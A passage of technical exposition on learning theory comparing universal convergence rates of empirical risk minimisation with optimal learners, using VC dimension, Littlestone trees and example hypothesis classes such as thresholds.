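The entry o(1/√n) means that √n times the mean excess risk tends to zero for every distribution, but no faster rate holds for all of them. By Markov's inequality, the excess risk that ERM exceeds on 5 per cent of samples is also o(1/√n). In the last row, "arbitrarily slow" means that for every rate tending to zero, some ERM rule does no better on some distribution for infinitely many n.

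The last two rows differ in whether d is finite, but the value of d no longer affects the rate. Thresholds on the real line and half-spaces in nine dimensions are both in the second row, although their VC dimensions are 1 and 10. The class of all 1,024 labellings of ten points also has d = 10, but its rate is exponential. These results give no number for the running example, because the sample size at which the faster rate begins depends on the unknown distribution.

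Even in an infinite class, ERM can learn some distributions exponentially fast. For classes with finite VC dimension, Hanneke and Xu's condition for this amounts to a gap between L* and all larger risks in the class. The proof for finite classes uses the same kind of gap. Suppose H consists of the hypothesis that predicts 1 everywhere and those that predict 1 at a single integer. If predicting 1 everywhere is best, the risks of the other hypotheses do not come arbitrarily close to L*, and ERM has an exponential rate.

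Other learners can converge much faster than ERM on a fixed distribution. Hanneke and Moran find that the best possible rate for an infinite class H depends on its Littlestone trees. A Littlestone tree is a tree of objects in which each object has one branch for each of its two possible labels, and every finite path agrees with some hypothesis in H. If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, some learner achieves a nearly exponential rate such as exp(−n/ln n).

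Thresholds on the real line have an infinite tree, because one can keep halving the interval that contains the threshold. The best rate for them is o(1/√n), the same as for ERM. Thresholds on the positive integers have no infinite tree, so a nearly exponential rate is possible, while ERM guarantees only o(1/√n). The class of all functions on pairs of natural numbers that never decrease in either coordinate also has no infinite tree, although its VC dimension is infinite. Some learner has a nearly exponential rate on this class, but ERM can be arbitrarily slow.
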